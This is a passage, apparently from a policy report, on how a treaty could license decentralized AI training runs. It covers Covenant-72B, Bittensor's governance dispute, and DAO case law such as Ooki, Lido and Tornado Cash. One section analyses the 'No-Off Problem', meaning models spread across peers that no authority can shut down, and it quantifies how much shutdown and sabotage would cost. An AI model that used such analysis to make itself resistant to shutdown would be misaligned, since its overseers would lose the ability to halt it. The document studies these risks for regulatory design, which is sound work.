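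The facts point to Covenant AI, which decided what to train, steered the run and released the result under its own name. Peers resemble the contractors in the Commission's examples, who do the work but do not place the model on the market. Hugging Face only hosts the model. Bittensor's co-founders and key holders maintained a network that many other projects also used, and they did not release this model.

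Covenant AI might object that it had no contract with the peers and did not pay them, since the network issued the tokens they received as rewards. That weakens the comparison with contractors. But the alternative is to treat the consortium itself as the provider, and it consisted of at least 70 blockchain identities with no common agreement, address or officers. If the rule is meant to cover whoever coordinates the training, Covenant AI is the better choice because it acted as the coordinator.

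The commercial activity requirement is probably easier to meet here than in Marin's case. Bittensor rewards the operators of its projects in tokens, and Covenant AI was building a business renting out computing power alongside its training work. Because the model is open, some of the duties may not apply. The European Commission allows exemptions for models under free and open-source licenses if their providers are transparent enough.

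Covenant AI could also have supplied the estimate of computation that the Commission expects before a large run. It planned at the outset for at least 1.2 trillion tokens, which for 72 billion parameters comes to

6 × 72 billion × 1.2 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Measuring the actual total was harder because the team received only the peers' updates and could not count the tokens each had processed. It multiplied the number of active peers by the amount of text each should have handled on the recommended hardware, and corrected for failed uploads. As a rough check, the published settings (an average of 16.9 contributing peers, 30 steps a round, 192 passages of 2,048 tokens a step and 6,190 rounds) give about 1.23 trillion tokens, 12% more than the 1.1 trillion reported. Failed uploads may explain the gap, which is within the Commission's 30% margin. A run close to a legal threshold would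 need better records from its peers.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, a few weeks after announcing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) quotes Dare's statement on X about Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled it: "That promise is a lie." Dare accused Steeves of controlling the triumvirate and making changes without process or consensus. He also alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant AI's projects, taken away its power to moderate its own community channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete, and timed token sales to put pressure on the company.

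Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, using Bittensor's word for newly issued tokens. He admitted to selling some tokens, worth less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and to briefly stopping Dare from deleting critical posts. He said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant, and he did not answer the charge that he controlled the triumvirate.

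Both men may be partly right about the payments because of how Bittensor distributes them. The network consists of 128 projects called subnets, each with its own token. Gaspar (2026) explains in *State of Bittensor* that since November 2025 a subnet's share of new tokens has depended on how much money investors move into or out of it, averaged over roughly 87 days. Gaspar works for a crypto broker and discloses a business interest in the network, but these rules are not in dispute. Under these rules, anyone with a large holding can reduce a subnet's future payments by selling. Steeves could have done this without any special control over the network, though a small sale would have had a small and gradual effect.

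A subnet can also stop rewarding its own contributors by "burning", or destroying, their tokens. Steeves said he had sold because Covenant AI's subnets were not running and were burning nearly all of these rewards. If so, the contributors had lost almost all their pay before anyone announced a departure. In mid-April, 67 of the 128 subnets burned at least 99% of contributors' rewards, according to Gaspar. The triumvirate could also cut payments by upgrading the network and changing the formula. Steeves's denial covers only his own powers as a token holder, so it does not rule this out.

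Covenant AI sold all its subnet tokens as it left, and Gaspar reports that their prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) puts the proceeds at about $10 million, based on blockchain records.

Steeves had the subnet working again within four days. He renamed it Teutonic, replaced Gauntlet with a contest between models and began with a model of 0.9 billion parameters. On Discord he promised to reach a trillion parameters, far more than either Teutonic-I or its planned successor.

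Dare still held the subnet's owner key when the new contest started, and Steeves told investors not to buy its token until they had settled the matter. Steeves could presumably start the contest without the key because validators, not the owner, assign the rewards. If an authority had registered the key's holder as the licensee, it would have been writing to Dare while Steeves ran the training.

### Stopping a run and losing a licensee

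Covenant-72B was already finished at the time of the departure, which is therefore only indirect evidence about stopping a run. It does show that payments are a way to control one. Contributors who rent servers need an income, and several people could reduce it without touching the machines. An order to stop payments would probably have ended a run like Covenant-72B within days, if the authority could reach the people who set the rewards.

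Stopping the organizer is less effective. Covenant AI's software was open and its checkpoints were public, so its successors could have resumed training the old model, but they chose to start over. Some people who had worked on distributed training in the subnet moved to another network, according to OpenAgents' *OAPN #3*, and Covenant AI said that it would continue elsewhere. One group had become three possible developers, each of which would have needed its own license for a run above the threshold.

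A licensee that leaves takes its knowledge and assets with it. If Covenant AI had held a license, it would still have had to file incident reports for Covenant-72B after April 9, but it no longer had a position in the network to protect or tokens that an authority might have seized. A treaty could require the licensee to keep money on deposit for as long as its duties last, and to give notice before selling its stake or handing over the technical keys. A rule like the one that bars Reed College from transferring its reactor license without consent would also help, though an authority could hardly enforce it against someone who simply starts a new validator.

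Bittensor adopted its own system, called Conviction, that resembles such a deposit. A subnet's operators must lock up tokens to keep their ownership, so investors can see in advance if the operators are preparing to leave. Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that the system went live in late May. It gives operators more to lose but also makes them easier to replace. Steeves said investors could shift their support to "another team, or agent, to manage the system". A licensing authority that had checked one developer's competence could then find that token holders had chosen a different one.

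Teutonic-I shows how hard it might be to identify the next licensee. Dendrite Holdings published the model from its own account. The technical report lists Steeves as first author and "Bittensor Subnet 3 (Teutonic)" as its institution, which appears to be the name of a project rather than a legal body. Contributors chose how to train, but the organizers fixed the architecture, adjusted the mixture of 12 datasets used for judging and set the margin needed to win. Whoever made the organizers' decisions is the most likely coordinator. In Europe, Dendrite Holdings is more likely to count as the provider, because it released the model under its own name.

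### A model that nobody can halt

A training run with no organizer would be the hardest to license. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes how one might work. Long supports the idea and works at Pluralis Research, the company that splits models between peers. Contributors would earn shares in a model in proportion to the computation they supplied. The model would stay spread across their machines, and users would need credentials from the shareholders to run it.

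The shares are worth something only if nobody can copy the whole model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take more computation than training the model from scratch. Splitting a model does not guarantee this, since peers who have collectively held every part could reassemble it.

Long expects payment to attract far more computing power than volunteering does. Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10^18 operations a second) in March 2020. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could do about 300 times as much. But paid Bitcoin miners drew about 17 gigawatts of electricity in 2022, about 70 times what those chips would need. Payment can produce a network this large when the machines are easy to buy, but Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, and a training network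 would have to compete with the largest companies for chips that can.

Long considers the "No-Off Problem" the most serious risk of such a system. A company can cut the power to its data center on the orders of a few people, but a shared model keeps working as long as enough peers remain to hold all its parts, and new peers can join. To shut down a capable model, the peers who earn money from it would have to give up that income at about the same time, and newcomers would have to turn it down. Kryś and colleagues agree that the problem has no clear solution. They point out that even an open-weight model needs specialized computers to run at scale, usually in data centers that a government can reach, and that a true peer-to-peer network might remove this last way to intervene.

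Long writes at one point that all participants would have to withdraw, but this overstates the difficulty. Suppose a model has 32 parts and ten peers hold copies of each. It fails as soon as one part has lost all ten copies. If each peer independently has a probability q of going offline, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − q^10)^32

The chance that at least one part of the model has no copies left online is about 3% if half the peers go offline at random, 60% if 70% do, and 97% if 80% do. An authority that knew which ten peers held a particular part would need to stop only those ten. But the peers would have to go offline at nearly the same time, before the others could make new copies, and anyone with a saved copy of the missing part could restore it. Governments might manage such a shutdown if most of the machines were in a few cooperating countries.

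Outsiders could also sabotage a run, Long suggests, by joining it and sending bad updates. Whether they could afford to depends on how the network checks its contributors. One method is to make each contributor deposit a stake, recheck a small share of the work and destroy the stake of anyone caught cheating. If honest work costs c and the network checks a share p of it, cheating does not pay when the stake S satisfies

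p × S > c

If work costs $50 and has a 1% chance of being checked, the stake must exceed $5,000 to deter cheating. A government that didn't care about profit would lose one such stake per hundred bad updates on average, or about $50 per update, which is roughly what honest participation costs. It could afford that, but it would need to submit enough bad updates to overcome the network's other defenses. Better protection against cheats would also make a dangerous run harder to stop. If networks find a cheap way to check all work, sabotage will no longer be possible, and Long sees physical disruption of communications as perhaps the only remaining option.

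### Whether openness and shared governance lower the risk

Despite the No-Off Problem, Long concludes that shared training would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies would have less reason to race if a pooled effort could outdo any of them. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model instead of depending on one built abroad. Hidden flaws would be easier to find because the data and methods would be public. Since nobody could extract the model, removing its safeguards would require the other owners' agreement.

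The claim about racing has little support so far. Pooled runs are still far smaller than the leading companies' runs, and Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to adopt any improvement in decentralized training that helps them. The argument about smaller countries is stronger, because a share in a pooled model would cost them much less than a frontier data center.

Projects have varied in openness. Covenant AI named its data and published its checkpoints, but it could not observe what peers did on their own machines. The page for Teutonic-I does not identify the 12 judging datasets or document any safety training, and contributors trained on whatever data they chose. A public recipe helps an inspector only if the contributors follow it. A model whose weights nobody can extract would also be harder to examine internally than an ordinary open-weight model.

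The safeguard against tampering depends on that same property, which Covenant-72B did not have. If a network achieved it, a licensing authority would gain one advantage. With no published weights to chase, it could remove the model from use if it managed to shut down enough of the network.

Shared governance is the weakest part of the argument. The owners in Long's proposal would vote on how to use a model that pays them, and Long's account of the No-Off Problem explains why they would be slow to turn it off. Bittensor's history also gives reason to doubt that distributing tokens among more people distributes control. Before 2025, its 64 largest validators nominally decided how to divide the payments, but Gaspar notes that a far smaller group controlled them because votes were weighted by stake. In 2026, when Dare and Steeves fell out, three people could still change the network's software.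 The stated plan was to replace those three by the end of the year with a rotating group of leading operators and validators. Having more owners would make it harder for one person to misuse a model, but also harder to find someone who could accept an order to stop.

### Whether any run is fully decentralized

Kryś and colleagues found that no training protocol was fully decentralized in mid-2025, and the same appears true of the known large runs in December 2026. Covenant-72B came close in one respect, because each peer combined the selected updates itself instead of relying on a central server. But a validator selected those updates, and a single team set the terms. Teutonic, Orion-100B and the Pluralis runs also had organizers in charge. Victor reports another demonstration, with a 176-billion-parameter model, but it involved only four machines connected over the internet.

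Long's five technical requirements are that a system work over ordinary internet links, train models too large for any one peer, let peers come and go, withstand malicious peers without a central server, and accept unequal hardware. Long found no system in 2024 that met all five. Covenant-72B worked over ordinary links and let peers come and go. But it did not split the model across peers and relied on a validator to exclude bad updates, and each peer was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Pluralis has since split models across consumer hardware, but those runs used less than a tenth of Covenant-72B's computation, and the company still decided which machines could join.

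## How law treats groups that have no company

A training run can have an organizer in charge but no company that could apply for a license, as may have been the case with Covenant-72B. A group can exist in law without registering, because many legal systems have default categories for such groups. Their members can be worse off than the owners of a company.

### Default partnerships and associations

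In New York, two or more people who "carry on as co-owners a business for profit" are a partnership. The law firm Proskauer quotes this statute in a discussion of groups run through blockchains. The people don't have to register or sign anything, and California's version adds that they form a partnership whether or not they intend to. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts. If 70 partners owe $2 million and the partnership has no money, a creditor who can find only one partner can pursue that person for the full amount. That partner would have to find the other 69 and ask them for their shares.

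The contributors to a decentralized run are not automatically partners, because a partnership requires co-ownership and profit. California presumes that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the share is pay for their work. Covenant-72B's peers earned tokens for useful updates, which looks more like pay than a share of profits. In Long's proposal for a model that nobody can halt, contributors would own shares in the model and vote on its use, so they would look much more like partners.

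A volunteer project that makes no profit is more likely to be an unincorporated association, a group that has not registered as a legal body. California defines one as two or more persons who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether for profit or not (Frost Brown Todd, *Not So Fast*, 2024). Courts also require that the group operate under a common name and that fairness require treating it as a legal entity. Such a group can sue and be sued under its name. In California, members of a nonprofit association are not liable for its debts merely because they are members, so an unpaid contributor to a group like the early EleutherAI risks less than a co-owner of a business.

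Other countries also have rules for groups that have no company. In Germany, people who agree to pursue a common purpose form a civil-law partnership even if they seek no profit, and they are usually liable for its debts. Anyone who makes an agreement in the name of an unregistered association can be personally liable for it. A treaty could therefore build on existing law in many member states, but the same group of contributors might be partners in one country and members of an association in another.

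A legislature can avoid this uncertainty by defining "person" broadly, as California's vetoed SB 1047 did. Its definition listed individuals, partnerships, joint ventures, companies, associations and committees, and ended with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". It therefore covered groups with no legal form, unlike SB 53, which leaves the word undefined. A regulator would still have had to prove that the members acted in concert. That should be easier to prove for peers who install the same software to train one named model than for strangers who modify each other's models in turn. The word "nongovernmental" suggests that the definition excluded state bodies, possibly including public universities.

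SB 1047 would also have required developers, before they started training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. A decentralized group could have counted as a "person" under the bill without being able to meet this requirement, and would then have broken the law by starting training. The bill would have applied only to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, so no known decentralized run would have been affected.

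### CFTC v. Ooki DAO

The closest precedent for a group acting without the required permission comes from finance. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members vote with tokens, and software carries out many of their decisions. Ooki DAO controlled a trading platform that had never registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts in the United States.

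From 2019, a company called bZeroX ran a trading platform that let people bet with borrowed money on cryptocurrency prices. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, controlled the platform through administrator keys, which let them change the code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. In August 2021 they transferred the keys to the DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use them. The platform kept taking orders and collecting fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

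On September 22, 2022, the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO. The DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC posted the court papers in the help chat on Ooki's website and in its forum, where someone soon started a conversation about the lawsuit. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, argued that this was not proper service, the legal term for delivering court papers.

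In its *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the objectors' arguments, including their comparison of suing a DAO to suing the internet. Judge William Orrick reasoned that the CFTC could have sued the company for how it used the keys, and could sue the token holders as a group for using the same keys. The holders had joined by consent, because anyone who did not want a vote could sell the tokens. Those who voted against a proposal or abstained still belonged to the group, and it seemed that those who never voted did too.

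Orrick accepted the forum post as notice partly because the forum existed to discuss Ooki's business and the DAO plainly knew about the case. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC’s Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) explains that the CFTC needed to notify only some token holders because it was suing the organization, not each holder. Bean and Kistner turned out to hold tokens, so Orrick had the CFTC serve them as well. By the same reasoning, a regulator might be able to serve a volunteer AI project through the Discord server where it plans its work.

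The objectors' argument about lawful purpose would matter more for AI. California courts have held that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because they have no lawful purpose. Orrick replied that running a trading platform is lawful for anyone who follows the rules. Training a large model would likewise be lawful for anyone with a license. But a group formed to train a kind of model that a treaty banned outright might fall outside California's definition. The federal definition does not require a lawful purpose, and a treaty should probably omit that requirement too.

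Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the crypto asset manager Grayscale, suggested in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that people stayed away because appearing would have identified them as members and might have made them personally liable. With no defense presented, Judge Orrick decided the case by default in June 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) explains that the Commodity Exchange Act defines "person" to include associations. Ooki DAO had broken three provisions, two of them by doing things that only registered businesses or exchanges may do. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each provision.

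Orrick also banned the DAO from further violations and ordered the removal of its website, saying this might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The order covered companies that hosted the site or registered its domain name, according to the CFTC (2023). A similar order would have less effect on a training run, because peers who already have the software and the model don't need a public website.

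The decision is a weak precedent because Orrick assumed that the CFTC's allegations were true and no member of the DAO contested them. The CFTC's head of enforcement nonetheless called it precedent-setting. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, had objected that holding people liable for voting would discourage them from taking part in a group's governance. The same could happen in an AI project if voting to halt a dangerous run made a contributor liable for it.

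### Samuels v. Lido DAO

A private investor tried to hold the wealthy members of a DAO liable by arguing that it was a partnership. Lido DAO runs a service that pools customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, and earns rewards on it by helping to operate the Ethereum blockchain. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued Lido and four firms that had invested in it. He claimed that the tokens were unregistered securities, which Lido should not have offered to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, 2025). He had not bought them from Lido or any of the four firms.

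In November 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Samuels could sue Lido, which the complaint described as a business with more than 70 employees, as a general partnership. According to Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Samuels alleged that three investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had influenced decisions and contributed expertise, but made no such allegation about a fourth, Robot Ventures. The judge let the claims against the first three go ahead and dismissed the one against Robot Ventures. All four had bought tokens, so the ruling turned on whether they had also allegedly taken part in management.

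An earlier California case gives some support for this approach. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* describes a 2023 ruling that users of bZx, later renamed Ooki, could sue the DAO as a general partnership. In both cases the judges ruled only that the complaints were detailed enough to proceed, so neither ruling proved that any of the investors was a partner. The Lido judge assumed that Samuels' allegations were true, and Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) notes that the DAO itself did not appear in court, although a related company did.

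Orrick had counted token holders who never voted as part of Ooki DAO, but only to decide whether the group could be sued. The Lido ruling concerned who might owe the group's debts, and it makes sense to require more involvement before making someone liable for those. A licensing authority could use both rules, treating everyone who could vote as a member when it serves notice on a project, but collecting penalties only from those who helped run it.

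### Tornado Cash and the authors of code

Tornado Cash mixed cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders could not tell whose money was whose. North Korean hackers used it, and in 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Much of Tornado Cash consisted of smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Its makers had permanently given up the ability to change some of these contracts.

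In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, users argued that the Treasury had no power to block those programs. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court agreed on November 26, 2024. The statute let the Treasury block foreign "property". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the judges reasoned that nobody can own a program if nobody can stop others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

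BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* predicts that the ruling will have a limited reach, because many DAOs keep some control over their software. Covenant AI changed the settings of its training run several times, so it could not have relied on the decision. The judges were also interpreting only one sanctions statute. A legislature could forbid people to operate or use a model that ran on a network nobody controlled, without treating the model as anyone's property.

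The government also prosecuted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders. Prosecutors focused on the services the founders ran around the unchangeable programs, including the website most people used to reach them. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted Storm on August 6, 2025, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions.

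Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) advises people who develop or operate such services to find out whether they need a license. That is sensible, but the offense covers more than operating without a license. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part of the charge about failing to register, leaving the claim that Storm had knowingly helped to move criminal money (more than $1 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*). The verdict therefore doesn't establish that someone who publishes code must hold a license. Two weeks later Matthew Galeotti, who was then running the Justice Department's criminal division, said that merely writing code, without ill intent, was not a crime.

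The case was still unresolved at the start of 2026. Storm had asked the judge to set aside the conviction, and in March prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges. Even if the conviction stands, a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

None of these cases concerned AI training, so their lessons for it are inferences. The table applies these lessons to the main roles in a decentralized training run.

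| Case | Coordinator | Token holder | Peer | Author of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ooki | May remain answerable after handing the keys to a group, if still a member | Part of the group, perhaps without ever voting | Could become a member if paid in tokens that carry votes | The founders' role in running the platform mattered more than having written it |
| Lido | Likely to be a partner if the project is a business and the coordinator co-owns it | May be a partner if active in management | Probably a supplier, unless it shares in profits and decisions | Not at issue |
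| Van Loon | Gets little help from the ruling if it can still change the system | Not at issue | Not at issue | Code that nobody can alter may not count as property |
| Storm | May commit a crime by knowingly running a service for criminals | Not at issue | Not at issue | At risk mainly if also running the service |

Under Ooki, peers in a training network could realistically count as members. People who supplied assets to the Ooki platform received tokens with voting rights in return. A training network that paid for computation in the same way would make its suppliers members, even if they had no interest in governance.

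### The Financial Action Task Force's standard

American courts have dealt with these groups case by case, after the fact. The closest equivalent to international licensing of decentralized groups is a standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards are not treaties, but it evaluates countries and publicly lists those with serious failings, which can make it harder for them to do business with foreign banks.

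Since 2019, FATF has expected countries to license or register businesses that exchange, transfer or hold cryptocurrency for others. Decentralized finance, or DeFi, offers similar services through smart contracts. Under FATF's 2021 guidance, the requirement also applies to a person who has "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi service, but not to the software itself. That person might be a developer, an investor, a foundation or a holder of many voting tokens, even if they don't call themselves the operator.

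FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) divides DeFi services into three kinds. The first kind has controllers whom a regulator can identify, and countries should always regulate these services. The second has controllers who hide behind pseudonyms. FATF's standard applies to these services too, but if a country cannot enforce it, FATF advises treating them in practice like services with no controller. The third kind has no controller and falls outside the standard, although FATF still expects countries to reduce the risks by other means.

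A regulator can look for a controller by asking who holds most of the voting tokens, who has administrator privileges, who can approve upgrades and who profits. FATF found that many services that call themselves decentralized have a controller. In the SafeMoon fraud, for example, the perpetrators secretly kept control of important technical functions and used it to take investors' money.

The same questions would work fairly well for AI. A regulator asking them about Covenant-72B would have identified the team that set the training schedule and whoever ran the main validator. Chroma's pseudonymous maker would count as a controller, but the regulator could not readily identify them. No known large run would count as truly decentralized. "Sufficient influence" is broader than the test of control for a licensee, because an investor or an infrastructure provider might have influence over a run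 without being able to direct it. A treaty that borrowed the phrase could create several potential licensees for each run, and would need a rule for choosing among them.

The standard has produced very few licenses so far. Of the 143 jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey, 132 had not implemented the standard for the DeFi services it covers, according to FATF's announcement (2026). Only two of 142 had ever licensed or registered such a service. The survey is part of FATF's seventh progress update (2026), published on July 16, almost five years after the guidance. The compliance company 21 Analytics adds that four jurisdictions had introduced licensing or registration requirements for these services, and that one reported taking enforcement action.

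Most of the 140 governments had not put the rule into practice, so those figures do not show that they looked for controllers and failed to find them. If the two that issued licenses or registrations are among the four with specific requirements, half of the countries that seriously tried found at least one licensee, though four is too few to generalize from. Many countries also have little DeFi to license, since North America and Europe account for about 60% of transactions and the 20 largest services for more than 70% of activity. Some gaps are deliberate. The European Union's main law on crypto-assets excludes services that run in a fully decentralized way without any intermediary.

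Identification is still an obstacle. FATF reports that regulators struggle with the lack of a legal form, unclear locations and their own shortage of technical staff. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF publishes targeted update on implementation of the FATF Standards* (2026) notes that earlier updates described the same difficulty in finding out who has control. A licensing authority for AI would have some advantages over financial regulators, because a large training run needs far more hardware than a financial program does and few organizations can pay for one. But it would have less time to act. DeFi services stay online for years while regulators investigate, while training Covenant-72B took three months. An authority that took as long as the financial regulators have would usually find its licensee after the model was finished.

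### Wyoming's legal form for decentralized groups

A regulator would have less investigating to do if these groups had a legal form they were willing to use. Wyoming created one with its Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, which took effect in July 2024. Such an association, often called a DUNA, needs at least 100 members who agree to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. It is a legal entity separate from its members and continues to exist when they leave.

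The act suits groups that have no board. Members can join by acquiring tokens and make decisions through software, and the association can appoint administrators for particular tasks. The association may run a business and pay people reasonably for their work, but it must put profits toward its common purpose instead of distributing them to members. Members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it, which removes most of the danger that the Ooki and Lido rulings created for token holders. In 2025, token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest decentralized finance services, voted to adopt this legal form.

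A permissionless training run would not always qualify as a DUNA. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributing identities over the whole run, so its peers alone might not have met the 100-member minimum, although token holders might have made up the difference. The association could have paid the peers for their computation. Long's proposal would not work as a DUNA, because contributors would expect a return on their shares in the model. The act also applies only to groups that choose it, so it gives a regulator no power over people who prefer to remain unorganized.

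As a licensee, a DUNA would pass the test of identity and could pass the test of duration. Whether it passed the other three would depend on its rules. If members had to vote before anyone could stop a training run, a week of discussion might be too long. Its only assets might be its own tokens, which could lose most of their value on the day an authority suspended its license. The act allows but doesn't require it to appoint an agent to receive legal papers. A licensing authority would want an appointed agent, an administrator who can halt the training without a vote, and a deposit in ordinary money.

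### Requiring a legal form before a run starts

A treaty could go further and forbid any run above the threshold until the participants had formed a legal body and obtained a license for the run. The British Companies Act of 1862 similarly required groups of more than 20 people to register as a company before carrying on most businesses for profit, and some limit of this kind survived until 2002. In an 1880 case, Lord Justice James said the rule existed because the membership of large trading groups kept changing, so people who dealt with them did not know who they were contracting with. An AI authority would have the same problem with a run whose peers come and go.

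The main benefit would be simpler proof. To get a judgment against Ooki DAO, the CFTC had to persuade a judge that the token holders were a group, had joined by consent and shared a purpose. Under a compulsory rule, an authority would need to show that a training run had exceeded the threshold, that no registered body held a license for it, and that the defendant had knowingly taken part. The offense would no longer depend on whether the participants were partners or an association, though that might still determine who paid for any harm.

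The rule would also make the members decide early who is in charge. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, Dare held the owner key while Steeves ran the new contest. A registered body would have needed a document stating who could act for it, and the authority could have required it to report any change.

Registration should not be slow or expensive. LAION's registration took about seven months, more than twice as long as the training of Covenant-72B, and a delay like that would be a serious burden. The authority could offer standard statutes and register a group within a few days, then spend its time on more important questions, such as who controls the run. It would also have to decide in advance how to treat a project like Teutonic, whose organizers could not directly know how much computation contributors were using. The duty to register could begin when the organizers announce a plan that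 might reasonably exceed the threshold.

One objection is that only cooperative groups would comply. Someone who wants to train a dangerous model in secret will not fill in a form, and Chroma's maker has not even given a name. Ooki's founders had a company and gave it up, allegedly to escape regulation. For people like these, the rule creates another offense without helping the authority identify them. The FATF figures support the objection, since a duty to be licensed has done little by itself to get controllers to come forward.

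Most of the groups in question are not trying to evade anything, though the objection is correct about determined evaders. EleutherAI and LAION registered without any license requiring it, and Marin and the Swiss and EUROPA projects already involve established institutions. Many DeFi services stay informal because informality has few drawbacks for them and their founders fear that registration will attract a regulator. A treaty could give AI groups an incentive to register by granting limited liability to licensed bodies and leaving members of all other groups personally liable for the group's debts, as in a partnership. Pseudonymous contributors might ignore that risk, but a coordinator who raises money publicly and signs contracts for chips has more reason to take it seriously.

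Under limited liability, a licensed body could cause more damage than it could pay for while its members kept their own money. The authority could require insurance or a deposit, and keep coordinators personally responsible for making false statements or ignoring an order to stop. It should not accept a registered shell whose officers have no access to the training system. Otherwise, a group could comply by registering a nonprofit in an afternoon while still making its real decisions in a private chat.

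## Whether academic and open projects should be exempt

A treaty could avoid most of these difficulties by exempting universities, nonprofits and open projects, so that nobody would have to find a licensee for them. Some laws already have similar exemptions. None of these laws requires a license to train, so the exemptions instead excuse developers from disclosing information or managing risks, but the drafters of a treaty would probably start from their wording.

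### What existing laws exempt

The European Union's AI Act excludes research in two ways. It does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, which benefits companies as much as universities. A university that trained a very large model, studied it internally and never released it would therefore have no duties as a provider. If it published the weights for anyone to use, it could hardly claim that research was the model's only purpose, though it might still argue that the release was not a commercial activity.

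The Act's open-source exemption is narrower. According to the European Commission, developers of qualifying models don't have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or documentation for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. But they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

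To qualify for the open-source exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must let people use, change and redistribute it without paying. A cautious university that licensed its model for research use only would therefore lose the exemption, although it would have a stronger claim to the research exclusion.

Models that pose systemic risk get no open-source exemption. The recitals, which explain the Act's reasoning, state that openness is not enough reason to drop the safety duties and that problems may be harder to correct after an open release. A successor to the Swiss model Apertus would cross the 10^25 threshold if it used 60% more computation than Apertus did. Its developers could then argue to the Commission that it was less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agreed, the extra duties would end.

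New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, bases an exemption on the type of developer. It exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are engaging in academic research. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, would not qualify because it is not a college, even though the engineers do much the same work as they did at Stanford.

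SB 53's definitions make no exception for universities or nonprofits. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a basic report on it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year must also write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

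In an earlier version of the law, legislators set the revenue test at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They later raised it to $500 million, according to a subsequent Assembly analysis. In the law's findings, as published by AGORA, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

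The US federal framework of 2026 covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It therefore exempts open-weight developers whatever their size or legal form.

### The same model from three developers

These rules give different results for the same training run. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights under a free license. At $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, the computing would cost roughly $280 million to $420 million. The developer could be a university, a nonprofit using donated computers, or a company that supplies the chips and engineers while a university runs the project.

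| Rule | University | Nonprofit with donated computers | Company working through a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exempt while the model serves only research; all systemic-risk duties if the release counts as commercial | The same | The company becomes the provider if it has the model developed and markets it as its own |
| RAISE Act | Exempt to the extent that the work is academic research | Not exempt as a college | The university may be exempt; the company's position depends on its part in the training |
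| SB 53 | Covered, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Covered, probably with lighter duties only | The company is covered if it "initiated" the training |
| US federal framework | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the weights are public |

Under California's revenue test, a large research university with a hospital would have the heavier duties even if its AI laboratory were small, because it can take in several billion dollars a year. Oddly, the nonprofit would probably avoid them. SB 53's definitions do not specify whether donated computing counts as revenue, but this gift would be under $500 million anyway. The donor's revenue would count only if the donor controlled the nonprofit or both were under common control.

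SB 53 requires the basic report when a developer deploys a model, and "deploy" does not include giving somebody access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Partners in a consortium could therefore exchange copies throughout training without publishing a report. An exemption from a license would matter earlier, because it would determine whether training could start.

### How far behind the largest pooled runs are

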